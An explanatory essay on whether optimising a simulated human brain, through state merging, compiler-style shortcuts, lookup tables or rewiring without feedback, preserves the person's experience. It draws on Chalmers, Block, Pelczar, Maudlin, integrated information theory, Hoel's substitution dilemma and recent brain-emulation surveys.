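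Renkin and colleagues define this looser standard. A smaller machine is acceptable if every output it produces is one the original could also have produced from the same inputs, even if the two machines aren't equivalent. A group of states can then be merged only if one answer suits them all. It isn't enough for each pair to share an answer. Someone thinking about a lunch meeting might say "lunch" or "work". That state shares one answer with the hungry state and another with the worried state, but no single answer fits all three. The programmer can merge any two but must keep the third separate.

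*SemML 2.0* (2026), which presents a tool for building controllers from logical specifications, extends minimisation to machines that can choose among several outputs. In these machines the choice doesn't affect the next state. In people it can, because someone who says "nothing much" may remember saying it, and a later question could reveal that. An emulation would have to keep its later answers consistent with the one it gave, but it wouldn't have to remember what the original was really thinking unless some further question would have made the original admit it.

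### Thoughts that amount to a few bits

Minimisation also measures how much of a thought the optimised program has to keep. Suppose a thought could leave an emulation in any of a million states, which fall into four groups of equivalent states. Two bits are enough to record the group, and nothing else about the thought can ever affect the output. In general, k groups need about log₂ k bits. The programmer can replace the thought with any state that needs fewer computing resources, as long as it keeps those bits and leads to the right states afterwards.

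The tune example shows how much could be removed. In the original mind, state A might be a rich experience of an orchestra playing. If the only question is which tune it is, a label is enough. If someone could also say "Hum the next bar", the program must keep track of the current bar. For a tune with 64 bars, that takes six more bits, along with a stored copy of the score. The program could then use the counter and score to answer every question about the tune that this mind can answer, without any music playing.

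In 2024, the defender of the reportability claim doubted that a few bits could replace a human thought. The best reason for this doubt is that someone can always ask for more detail. A description of just 25 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, could carry up to about 330 bits. Follow-up questions about the instruments, the mood or the memories that the tune brought back could add many more. So a programmer who must preserve the answers to every question usually can't reduce a human thought to two or three bits.

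But even with follow-up questions, the number of bits is far smaller than the amount of activity in the brain. The nine or so letters in Sperling's experiment carry about 42 bits, if each could be any letter of the alphabet. People's brains used a vast number of signals to represent those letters, and any signals that couldn't affect any answer could be removed.

Having fewer states doesn't always reduce the memory or computation a program needs. Merging A with A* takes the tune machine from four states to three, but it still needs two bits of memory. The programmer does save the work of maintaining the trace. In a real emulation, most of the computing resources would probably go into computing each step, which minimisation doesn't address.

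### Replacing the work between states

The table for the tune machine lists where each input leads, but not how the machine gets there. One machine could go from I to A by simulating an ear, an auditory cortex and a slowly forming recognition of the melody. Another could look up the entry for input a in the table. Both have the same states, make the same transitions between them and give the same outputs. Minimisation fixes which distinctions a program must keep, but leaves the programmer free to choose how to compute each transition. So a rewrite could remove much of the thinking even from a mind with no pair like A and A*. Minimisation doesn't settle whether the shortest program that computed the same transitions would be conscious.

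Smaller time steps don't remove this freedom. Suppose an emulated woman multiplies 17 by 24 in her head. She works out that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and adds them to get 408. If someone interrupts her halfway, she will say she has got to 340, so that thought is reportable. The optimised program could multiply the numbers directly and hold back the answer until she would have given it. If someone interrupted, it could use the elapsed time to work out that she would have reached 340, and have her say so. It has to keep her state halfway through 17 × 24 distinct from her state halfway through 17 × 25, but it doesn't have to carry out her steps for either.

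Two simple compiler optimisations illustrate the difference between removing a distinction and replacing the work. Dead-code removal deletes instructions that never run or whose results the program never uses, such as those that keep the sorting program's tally. Constant folding replaces a calculation with its result when the result is always the same. If a program multiplies 60 by 60 by 24 to get the number of seconds in a day, the compiler can do the multiplication once and store 86,400.

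If the reportability claim is true and the guarantee covers all inputs, no thought is dead code in the strict sense, since every thought could affect some answer. Constant folding could still remove a thought that affects answers, as long as its result is always the same. The number of seconds in a day may affect everything the program prints, but the compiler can still replace the multiplication with its result. Suppose that whenever someone asks an emulated man for his old telephone number, a chain of associations runs through his memory and always ends in the same digits. The optimiser could store the digits instead of running the chain. It would also have to reproduce any later effects of the associations, such as a change of mood that shows in his next sentence, but it could store those too if they were always the same.

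A third change is more worrying for anyone who relies on the reportability claim. If a program calculates something but uses it only when a certain input arrives, a compiler can sometimes move the calculation to the place where the program uses it. An emulation might have a tune in its head that would affect nothing except its answer to "What are you thinking?" The rewritten program could store which tune it was, simulate it only if someone asked, and then give the same answer as the original. The outputs would be the same for every possible sequence of inputs, so the strictest guarantee would permit the change.

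The rewritten program could still communicate the thought on any day, as green leaf requires, but until someone asks, it stores only instructions for producing the thought. This works only for idle thoughts. Most thoughts soon affect a mood, a memory or another thought that in turn affects behaviour, and the program must compute those effects somehow. The tune in someone's head on the train could easily have no such effects.

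### Whether timing protects a thought

A blank counts as an output in a finite-state machine, so an answer that comes one step late is a different output. The definition of equivalence therefore covers timing if the observer counts in steps. A company that wants an emulation to run ten times faster can't also require it to take as much real time as before, so it would more likely measure timing by the clock in the emulation's simulated world. The program could then do each step's work in a tenth of the time, provided that every word came at the right moment on that clock.

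Even if an observer measured real time, a programmer could replace the sorting program's tally with an instruction to wait, without the observer noticing. The same would work for the woman's multiplication. Timing carries only a few bits about a thought, and a program can store those bits without storing the thought. The computer would run no faster, but it could save electricity or run something else during the pause.

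### The limits on checking

A customer might want proof that an optimised emulation has the same outputs as the original. No method can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose a checker could. Given any program P, someone could write another that runs P silently and prints "done" if P finishes. They could then use the checker to compare this program with one that runs for ever and prints nothing. The two would have the same outputs only if P never finishes, so the result would show whether P finishes. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly for every P, so the checker can't exist.

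Turing's result applies to programs with unlimited memory. An emulation on a real computer has a limited number of states, so Moore's procedure would work on it in principle. According to Berstel and colleagues, the fastest general method known, Hopcroft's algorithm, takes time proportional to k × n × log n for a machine with k inputs and n states. That is quick for a million states. But an emulation that stored only one bit for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would have 2 to the power of 86 billion possible states. That number has about 26 billion digits, and no computer could list that many states.

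The questions could also be impossibly long. In a machine with n states, each useful round of splitting adds at least one group, and there can't be more than n groups. So if any sequence of inputs separates two states, one with at most n − 1 inputs does. For the four-state mind, that limit is three inputs, though one is enough. For the emulation, the limit is more inputs than any possible life could contain. Ordinary thoughts probably need only a short question, but someone who says that every thought has potential influence "in principle" may be relying on questions too long for anyone to finish asking.

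Compilers avoid having to decide equivalence in general by applying only rules that are safe for every program, such as constant folding, and leaving the code alone where no rule fits. An emulation optimised this way would probably keep many unnecessary states because no rule covers them, and these might include some thoughts that have no influence on output.

Training a smaller network to replace part of an emulation, by contrast, doesn't prove that the outputs will stay the same. Engineers can compare the new network with the old one on signals they have recorded or invented, but this shows only whether the two match on those signals. A company could sincerely promise that its emulations would behave the same for all inputs after testing only a sample of the inputs it expected. If the smaller network had lost the answer to a question outside that sample, the company would find out only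 if somebody asked that question.

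## Whether the same behaviour guarantees the same experience

Suppose a company's optimised emulation would answer every possible question exactly as the original would. A customer could still wonder whether it feels the same as the original, or feels anything. The best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). But Chalmers imagines replacing the parts of a brain with equivalents while keeping their organisation, whereas an optimiser changes the organisation too.

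### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the fading qualia argument, as Mogensen presents it, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has silicon chips instead of neurons, but the same functional organisation as Dave, down to the job that each neuron does. Chalmers supposes that Robot has no experiences and tries to show that this leads to absurdity:

1. Replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that does the same job, then another, until only chips remain and Dave's brain has become Robot's.
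2. The functional organisation stays the same throughout, so at every stage the person behaves as Dave would and says that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud.
3. If Dave has experiences and Robot has none, then somewhere along the series the experience either stops suddenly or fades gradually.
4. It can't stop suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then turn a rich experience into none, and we know of no such arbitrary jumps in the laws of nature.
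5. It can't fade gradually either. Someone halfway along, called Joe, would see pale pink and murky brown in place of bright red and yellow, and would hear the crowd as a distant rumble. He would still say and believe that the game was vivid, although he is rational and his brain is functioning normally.
6. Therefore Robot has experiences too.

Block disputes step 5. He denies that Joe's brain is functioning normally, because its introspective processes are badly wrong about Joe's experience. People with Anton syndrome make a similar mistake when they insist that they can see, although damage to the visual cortex has left them blind. But that damage explains their mistake, whereas no test of how Joe's brain functions would find a fault. Mogensen adds that Joe would be less surprising if Lamme were right that visual experience occurs at the back of the brain, whether or not the areas involved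 in introspection receive the information. Even a healthy person's experience could then differ from their judgement about it.

Chalmers compares brains at a level of detail fine enough to determine everything the person could do. Taken literally, this standard allows quite coarse descriptions, such as one that divides a brain into ten large modules and specifies each module's output for every sequence of inputs. But in his argument Chalmers replaces neurons one at a time, and Joe keeps Dave's beliefs because every process that produces them is still there in the same arrangement.

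### Replacing larger parts

An optimiser might replace a thousand simulated neurons with a smaller network, or a whole region with something that matches only the signals going in and out. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that such replacements would preserve experience as well as behaviour. He imagines Blocky, whose brain is just like yours except that a computer running a huge set of spreadsheets replaces the visual cortex. The computer responds to any signals from the eyes by sending the rest of the brain the same signals your visual cortex would.

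A switch can exchange Blocky's spreadsheets for your visual cortex. If the spreadsheets produced no visual experience, flipping the switch back and forth would make Blocky's vision come and go. But the rest of his brain would receive the same signals throughout, so he would still believe his vision was steady. Pelczar thinks a sane, sober person couldn't miss such a change and concludes that Blocky sees what you see. He adapted this from Chalmers's companion argument about "dancing qualia", in which a silicon device copies the internal structure of the visual cortex as well as its inputs and outputs.

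Blocky is a persuasive case because the parts of his brain that form beliefs about what he sees are presumably still intact. The same reasoning might justify replacing his hearing, his sense of touch and so on, but it is harder to apply to the parts that form the beliefs. If the engineers replace those with something that merely produces the sentence "The colours are bright", there may no longer be anyone who believes it. The reasoning depends on it being hard to accept that a rational person could be badly wrong about his own experience, so it doesn't apply to a machine that has no beliefs to be wrong about.

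So the argument is stronger for an emulation with an optimised visual system than for one in which the optimiser has replaced the processes the person uses to think about what they see. To cover the second case, Pelczar needs to show that a system's inputs and outputs also determine its beliefs.

### Experience with no definite end

Mogensen resists the original argument without accepting that experience either stops suddenly or fades gradually. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain. If chips replace a few neurons, the result is clearly still a brain, but there is no precise number of replacements at which it stops being one. Halfway along the series, it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that Joe has Dave's experience, although he definitely has no other. Joe therefore isn't seeing pale colours and calling them bright, and there is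 no particular neuron whose replacement definitely ends the experience.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can discover. On their view, the experience ends with one particular neuron. Mogensen suggests this is less strange than it sounds. If you write "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are still bright yellow in the last legible sentence. Similarly, Joe's experience could remain vivid while the brain activity that carries it degrades, until nothing is left to carry it.

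This reply has to cover every order in which someone might replace the neurons. If all the visual neurons went first, one might expect Joe to lose his vision, keep his hearing and fail to notice the loss, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen therefore assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole, so Joe can't lose only his vision in this way. He regards this assumption as the weakest point in his reply, though Chalmers accepts a version of it. Mogensen also has to allow borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others reject. But human beings evolved from single cells by very small steps, so it would be surprising if there were no borderline cases.

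If experience requires living neurons, a faithful emulation never had any experience to lose through optimisation. But someone who thinks experience depends on neuron-by-neuron processing, in whatever material, can adapt Mogensen's reply. As an optimiser replaced more of that processing with shortcuts, it would become less clear that the original pattern was still there. The programmers could then remove the experience even though no single change definitely ended it, and the emulation would report nothing unusual.

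### A person as a lookup table

The most extreme shortcut is a machine that stores all its answers in advance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described one that looks up a sensible reply to the conversation so far, and he said it had the intelligence of a toaster. Philosophers call such a machine a Blockhead. In Pelczar's version, a computer with a collection of spreadsheets replaces your whole brain and controls your body by radio. For every possible state of your senses, each sheet lists the movement to make and the sheet to open next. Because the next sheet depends on what has happened before, a Blockhead can learn, and may answer the same question differently the second time.

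If there are n possible inputs at each step, then after i steps the table must cover nⁱ histories. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 9,000 words an hour. Someone with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could therefore say 10,000 to the power of 9,000 different things to a Blockhead in an hour, which is 1 followed by 36,000 zeros. Most of these would be nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 80 words (about half a minute of talk) would allow 10⁸⁰ possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

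A table for all the senses would be far larger. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, so if we count each fibre as on or off, a single moment of vision has 2 to the power of two million possible inputs, a number with about 600,000 digits. Merging the many interchangeable sheets, as one merges equivalent states, would shrink the table, but not nearly enough to fit it into the universe.

Nobody will ever optimise a whole person into a lookup table, then, but a table could replace a small part of an emulation. A part with 20 on/off inputs and no memory needs a table of only 1,048,576 rows, which an ordinary computer can store easily. If the part's output depended on its last five sets of inputs, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows. An optimiser could therefore use tables in many places where the original had a few neurons with little memory, and compute the rest.

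Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) asks where a giant lookup table would come from. A table filled in at random would almost certainly produce gibberish. To make one that talks about consciousness as a particular person would, someone must work out that person's responses, most obviously by simulating their brain for every possible sequence of inputs and recording the results. Yudkowsky argues that whatever consciousness explains the table's words was present in the process that produced the table. The table is therefore no counterexample to his view that talk about consciousness comes from consciousness.

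This is a good answer to someone who thinks the table's words come from nowhere, but it wouldn't reassure a customer about to be emulated by the table, because a recording of a dead woman's voice also owes its words to a conscious person. Filling in the table would be monstrous too, since the simulations would have to include every torture the person could undergo.

### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

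A LessWrong commenter said in 2024 that a person turned into a giant lookup table would remain the same algorithm, and accepted Blockheads as people without further argument. Pelczar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that beliefs, desires and intelligence are input-output properties of the brain. These properties include the activity of the neurons that receive signals from the body or send signals to it, and the way the outgoing signals depend on the incoming ones. On this view, the wiring in between can take any form.

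Pelczar gives two main arguments that thinking consists in having the right input-output properties. The first is that we normally think of beliefs as the direct causes of the behaviour that reveals them, and he says a brain's input-output properties are the direct causes of that behaviour. The second is that brains evolved mainly to think, and natural selection favoured them mainly for how they make bodies respond to the world. He admits that a critic could accept much of this and still insist that the wiring matters, so he goes through the reasons critics have given.

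David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that a Blockhead's responses were all written down beforehand. Pelczar imagines a demon who wrote down all your brain's possible responses before you were born, and now uses his notebook to move your brain from each state to the next. Pelczar argues that you would still have beliefs. Other critics object that a Blockhead searches its table very inefficiently, or doesn't compress information. Pelczar replies that efficiency saves resources but has nothing to do with whether a system thinks. A brain like ours might need far more energy in a world with different laws of nature, but it would still think.

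The reply about efficiency is convincing. The demon example is less so, because your brain still goes through all its usual states, which a Blockhead lacks. The example shows at most that looking things up doesn't prevent thinking.

Treating input-output properties as the causes of behaviour is also a problem. A lock opens for one key and not another because of the pins inside it. Saying that the lock is disposed to open for the first key describes what the pins make it do, without adding another cause. Similarly, someone can hold that beliefs are states of the wiring and that they directly cause behaviour.

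Another of Pelczar's examples resembles thoughts that have only internal influence. Suppose a region of your brain is in one state whenever you believe a certain claim and in another whenever you believe its opposite. Surgeons switch the region to the other state and, at the same moment, alter its connections so that the switch affects nothing else. Pelczar says that your belief hasn't changed. If introspection relies on that region and indicates otherwise, it is wrong, like a dashboard gauge disconnected from the engine. On this view, a difference that could never affect the brain's outputs cannot be a difference in belief. Anyone who accepts this can defend the reportability claim for beliefs, provided that the potential influence on outputs amounts to a report.

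Even on Pelczar's view, a deletion that preserves a system's output can be unsafe. He describes Nestor, a body that behaves like the actor Jackie Chan and whose control system contains your brain. Devices between your brain and the body translate the signals in both directions, so you believe you are living your ordinary life. Pelczar says there are two people here, because your brain has its own inputs and outputs inside the larger system. If an engineer replaced your brain without changing Nestor's behaviour, the person who behaves like Jackie Chan would survive, but you wouldn't.

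The disconnected copy of the secret-keeper is a similar case. Deleting it would leave the whole system's outputs unchanged, but the copy has its own input and output surfaces, though nothing is connected to them. So someone who thinks that inputs and outputs determine experience still has to decide which parts of a program to treat as separate systems before calling a rewrite harmless.

### Branches that never run

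A program can contain instructions for situations that never arise, such as the bug one commenter imagined in 2024. An emulation with that bug and one without it might go through exactly the same steps throughout their lives. If so, it is hard to see how their experiences could differ even slightly, though the defender of the reportability claim thought they would.

Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) uses this difficulty to argue that running the right program is not enough for consciousness. He imagines a machine called Olympia, in which a simple mechanism moves along a row of water troughs, filling or emptying them in a fixed order. For one particular input, the changes in the troughs match the steps of a supposedly conscious program. Olympia would make the same changes whatever the input, so it isn't running the program. Maudlin then attaches spare machinery that would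 take over and carry out the program's steps if the input were different. The whole device then counts as running the program, although the spare machinery never moves on this input.

If running the program is enough for consciousness, attaching the motionless machinery switches an experience on. Jamming the machinery with a wedge would switch the experience off again, even though every moving part would do the same as before. Maudlin concludes that it can't be true both that running the right program is enough for consciousness and that experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time.

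Someone who gives up the first belief can say that experience depends only on the calculations that actually happen, so skipping unused branches would be safe. But if the programmers of an emulation knew all its inputs in advance, they could skip every unused branch, then replace each remaining calculation with its stored result, and end up with a recording of the outputs. Hardly anyone thinks a recording has experiences, so the natural view is that replacing the calculations removed the experience.

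This view has to distinguish calculating a result from just producing it. When the emulated woman works out 17 × 24, her last step is to add 340 and 68. One device might add the numbers, while another always writes 408 at that point. Both write 408 here, but the first is an adder because it would have written something else if the numbers had been different. So the view relies on possibilities that never occur, though it was meant to leave them out.

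Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, suggest a way to count some of these possibilities and ignore others. Their theory makes consciousness depend on the computational structure that a system has because of its own causes and effects, not because of how an observer describes it. What the system would have done in other circumstances is part of this structure, but only if the parts that would have done it are also helping to produce its present state. This includes the adder, which is computing the present sum and would compute a different one if given different numbers, but excludes Olympia's spare machinery, which is idle. On this account, skipping a separate branch that never runs is harmless, but replacing the adder with a stored 408 might not be.

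The distinction fits these two examples well, but it is harder to apply to an emulation. Most simulated neurons are silent at any moment. A straightforward program would still read each one's value at every step, while a faster program could skip a neuron until a signal reached it. Both programs would produce the same firing in the same order, but it isn't obvious whether the skipped neurons are among the parts that produce the present state.

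In a faithful emulation, an unused capacity may not have a separate branch. The connections that would let someone describe a childhood holiday probably help with many other things, so on Kanai and Ma's account, removing that ability could change the person's experience even if nobody ever asked about the holiday.

### The same outputs from different wiring

Some scientific theories imply that rewiring a system can remove its experience without changing its behaviour. According to integrated information theory, how conscious a system is depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how much the causal structure of the whole goes beyond that of its parts. A system with no feedback between its parts, where signals only travel forwards, has a Φ of zero.

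In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published *The unfolding argument*, which uses the fact that networks without feedback can imitate networks that have it. Kanai and Ma give a small example of the method. Their system has two parts, x and y, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if the old value of x differs from the current input, and 0 otherwise. The system outputs x. It has feedback because x and y affect each other.

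To unfold the system, an engineer builds a separate copy of x and y for each step and connects each pair only to the next. Running it for 100 steps takes 101 copies of each part. The unfolded version gives the same outputs as the original for every sequence of up to 100 inputs, but signals in it never return to a part that they have already passed through. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do.
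2. For any network with feedback, some network without feedback would report and do the same things.
3. No experiment could therefore show that one is conscious and the other isn't.
4. So a theory that makes consciousness depend on feedback is either false or untestable.

Hanson and Walker (2019) show in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that the unfolded network's extra size isn't always necessary. This responds to the possible objection that the network is a poor comparison because it is so much larger. In their simplest example, both the original and the rewired system have two bits. In the original, the first bit becomes 1 only if both bits were 1, and the second becomes 1 if either was. In the rewired system, the first bit keeps its value and the second follows its original rule.

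| Bits now | Next bits in the original | Next bits in the rewired system |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Swapping the labels 01 and 11 in the original system turns its column into the rewired system's column. In both systems, three states stay as they are and the fourth leads to one of those three. But in the rewired system, the second bit never affects the first. Hanson and Walker calculate that the original has a Φ above zero in every state, while the rewired system has a Φ of zero. They do the same with a system of three bits and eight states.

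This matters for optimisation because no states have been merged. Each state of the original still has its own counterpart, which leads to the counterpart of the right next state. If integrated information theory is true, a rewrite that kept all of a person's states in this sense, not only the outputs, could still end the person's experience. Hanson and Walker think this counts against the theory, and that a measure of consciousness shouldn't change when only the labels do. Its supporters can reply that the physical wiring has changed too, and that their theory is about the wiring.

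The examples are limited because they receive no input except the passage of time, and an equivalent without feedback can be the same size only if the pattern of transitions is symmetrical in the right way. The Krohn-Rhodes theorem guarantees that every finite-state machine has an equivalent without feedback, but the equivalent may be larger. Hanson and Walker note that some computations need feedback to fit into a given number of parts. An optimiser trying to save memory might therefore have reason to keep the feedback in much of an emulated brain.

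Kanai and Ma object that unfolding preserves only a system's inputs and outputs. In an earlier paper, they treated two states as the same if they passed the test for merging states in a finite-state machine. They now think this test is too coarse for consciousness, because it puts a brain and a lookup table in the same class. Their new test also compares what each internal part would do if someone interfered with the system's internal parts. For example, holding y at 1 for three steps means holding one part of the original system but three parts of the unfolded one. The two systems therefore have different internal structures, even though their outputs match.

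This answers the claim that nothing relevant distinguishes the two systems, but not the complaint that nobody can test which differences matter. Under the new test, even the sorting program's tally could make two states different, since someone could change it directly. Kanai and Ma leave open which internal differences matter to consciousness. Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this kind of structure, an emulation that preserves enough of it has the same experiences as the original.

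### Hoel's dilemma

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) extends the unfolding argument to many other theories. A test of a theory of consciousness compares the experience the theory predicts from data about the brain's workings, such as a scan, with the experience researchers infer from what the person says or does. If the theory predicts the experience of seeing a dog but the person says "cat", the theory has failed.

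Now suppose someone replaces the brain with another system that would say the same things but works differently inside. The researchers infer the same experience as before, but the theory may predict a different one. Kleiner and Hoel call this the substitution argument. If a theory's predictions are independent of the data researchers use to infer experience, some substitution will produce a mismatch. But if the predictions depend strictly on those data, no mismatch can occur, so nobody can test the theory.

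Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, applies this to theories about programs. Let f be the function that pairs every input with its output. Let N be any program that computes f, and let K(f) be the shortest program that does. Mathematicians can prove that K(f) exists, even though there is no general method for finding it. Hoel's dilemma is then:

- If a theory attributes different experiences to N and K(f), it conflicts with the evidence, because the two programs behave identically and researchers would infer the same experience in both. Hoel counts the theory as falsified.
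- If a theory attributes the same experiences to every program that computes f, its predictions depend on f alone. So do the inferences that researchers draw from behaviour. Hoel concludes that the two can't conflict, and calls the theory trivial.

Dai's series of smaller and smaller programs would end at K(f). According to Hoel, a theory is false if it says the person's experience disappears somewhere along the series, and trivial if it says the experience never can. He counts as trivial Dennett's view that consciousness simply is the availability of information across the brain. Hoel mainly wants to show that large language models aren't conscious, and he argues this by comparing them with a lookup table that gives the same answers.

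The case against theories that distinguish N from K(f) depends on trusting the same reports equally from both programs. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes this condition explicit, since a substitution falsifies a theory only if researchers infer experience the same way before and after it. If they always infer it from inputs and outputs, every theory that distinguishes between systems with the same inputs and outputs will fail. But an optimised program's reports deserve less trust than a person's, because the optimiser selected the program for producing those reports.

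Hoel considers restricting the evidence to humans. He objects that this would protect theories artificially, and that nobody has explained how an experiment differs from a substitution. At least part of the difference is whether someone selected the system for its reports. Such selection is a matter of degree, and the distinction leaves researchers with very little evidence about optimised emulations, but it doesn't exempt theories from testing on people.

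The claim that the remaining theories are trivial also needs more support. In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) argues that the substitution argument does not work against a broad class of functionalist theories, because they have no suitable substitutions. Hoel rejects defences in which a theory's predictions always change with the evidence, since such a theory could never be wrong.

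But a theory can depend only on f and still be wrong. The function f covers every conversation that could take place, and a theory's predictions can depend on any of them, while researchers infer an experience from the few that do take place. Suppose a theory says that a system is conscious only if it could learn a new language. This depends only on f, but it would conflict with the evidence if someone whose severe memory disorder prevented them from learning a language convincingly described a headache.

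A theory might be true even if no evidence could ever contradict it. Hoel assumes, as he acknowledges, that trivial theories are false, because otherwise science could tell us nothing informative about consciousness. Pelczar believes that systems with the same input-output properties have the same experiences as a matter of natural law. If he is right, an emulation with the same input-output properties as the original brain would have the same experiences, even though this is difficult to test.

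K(f) may also be less alien than it sounds. The shortest program only has to be short, so it can be extremely slow. It might work by simulating the person's brain from a compact description, and so could go through all the person's thoughts. Whoever pays for an emulation, by contrast, usually wants speed and would accept a longer program full of stored answers. If timing counts as output, a slow program can still qualify when timing is measured on the emulation's simulated clock, but not when the observer uses an ordinary clock. Hoel treats exact timing as irrelevant.

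Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning could escape the dilemma for humans. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't replace someone who learns from every experience. Pelczar's Blockhead moves to a new sheet after each input, so unlike a fixed table, it can respond differently when the same question comes again. Hoel says his results rule out only static substitutes, and that a substitute which also learns might still work. An optimised emulation would have to learn, because people do and its customers would notice if it didn't.

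### What the theories imply for a rewrite

A programmer who wants to protect an emulation's experience can't just follow "functionalism". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of it, each of which ties consciousness to a different level of organisation. Most people would count both global workspace theory and higher-order theories as broadly functionalist, but they require an optimiser to preserve different things.

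According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, speech and planning. An optimiser could probably rebuild one of these systems without harming consciousness, as long as the broadcasting continued. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the person has a thought, or some other representation, of being in that state. The optimiser would then have to keep those representations, but could change the states they represent more freely.

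Integrated information theory applies to the physical machine, and its supporters argue that an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly without having the brain's experiences. If they are right, an emulation on such a computer would have no experiences for an optimiser to destroy. But if the emulation ran on hardware wired like a brain, removing even silent parts could change its experience, because Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, depends on what each part could do as well as on what it is doing.

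Of these theories, input-output functionalism is the most permissive about replacing modules, but it can be stricter than the others about deleting unused branches. If a branch would change the answer to some question, deleting that branch changes the system's input-output properties, even if nobody ever asks the question.

| Theory | Merging states that lead to the same outputs for all inputs | Replacing a module with one that has the same inputs and outputs | Skipping a branch that never runs but could have changed an output |
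|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory, on brain-like hardware | Can change experience if the wiring changes | Can change or end experience, especially if feedback disappears | Can change experience if it removes physical parts that could have acted |
| Global workspace theory | Safe if the states broadcast the same information | Probably safe for a specialised system; can end experience if the module does the broadcasting | Probably safe, unless it reduces the number of systems that information can reach |
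| Higher-order theories | Safe if the person represents both states in the same way | Probably safe if the person's representations of their own states remain; can end experience if the module produces them | Safe if consciousness needs an actual higher-order thought; not clearly safe if the capacity for one is enough |
| Input-output functionalism | Safe | Safe | Changes the system's mental properties, perhaps very slightly |
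| Kanai and Ma's intrinsic computational functionalism | Can change experience if the states differ in internal structure that matters | Safe only if the new module keeps the internal structure that matters | Safe if the branch is separate from everything that produces the present state |

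## What simplifying a simulated brain discards in practice

Nobody can yet test these theories on an optimised human emulation. But neuroscientists who simulate brains already leave a lot out, because they lack the data and computing power to include everything. They and researchers who study artificial networks have tried small versions of most of the changes an optimiser might make. The table lists these changes from mildest to most severe.

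| Simplification | What it keeps | What it discards | Where researchers have checked the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser chemistry | Neurons, connections and electrical signals | Many signalling molecules and most processes inside cells | A few rhythms and behaviours of small animals |
| Simpler neuron models | Connections and roughly when each neuron fires | The neuron's shape and the events in its branches | A few rhythms and behaviours of small animals |
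| A learned substitute for one neuron | The signals entering and leaving the neuron | Nearly everything that happens in between | Random inputs to a simulated rat neuron, and some unlike those used in training |
| A learned substitute for a region | The signals entering and leaving the region | The region's neurons and their connections | Small artificial networks, as a stand-in for brain regions |
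| A model trained only on behaviour | Patterns in what the person said and did | Everything about how the brain produced them | Behaviour similar to the recorded samples |

### How far brain models have come

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. By this definition, an optimiser that replaced those causes would turn an emulation into a simulation, even if no output changed.

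The fruit fly is the best example of what modellers can do with a complete wiring diagram. By September 2025, researchers had traced and checked every connection they could find in a female fly's brain and in a male's whole central nervous system. Models built from such diagrams cover the entire brain. They have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and what certain circuits do during feeding and grooming, which are a small part of a fly's behaviour.

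The diagrams come from electron microscope images. These show which neurons connect, but little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is or how easily a neuron fires. Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to separate individual cells and signals. They rated existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all of them.

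Research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the MIT researcher Davy Deng points out that the worm's complete wiring diagram is well established, yet nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulated worms, with simulated bodies, that reproduce some basic behaviours, but a program can do this without reproducing a worm's brain activity.

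Mapping a whole human brain is much further off. The largest piece imaged in enough detail to see individual connections is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers expect mapping a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor held in 2025, although such a processor could do the arithmetic fast enough. For brains of this size, the main obstacles are memory and moving data between chips, so an optimiser would have good reason to delete stored details as well as to speed up calculations.

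### Whether one level of the brain can run alone

The mildest simplification keeps the neurons and connections but leaves out some of the chemistry. Suppose a modeller describes a brain only by its connections and which neurons are firing. Many chemical states will fit the same description. If they all lead to the same next description, or to the same probabilities for it, a program can ignore the chemistry. Otherwise, it needs some of the chemistry to predict what the neurons will do. Moore's procedure for merging states applies a similar test.

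*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that the brain probably has no level of this kind between its behaviour and its biophysics. Computers separate software from hardware so that they can run new programs. Brains never have to load a new program, and keeping the two separate would use energy, so natural selection would not have favoured it. There is also some evidence that a neuron's firing depends on its mitochondria and on exactly where neurotransmitter molecules land. A chip that replaced a neuron might have to detect these molecules all over its surface and make new ones to send out, and it might turn out that only a neuron can do this.

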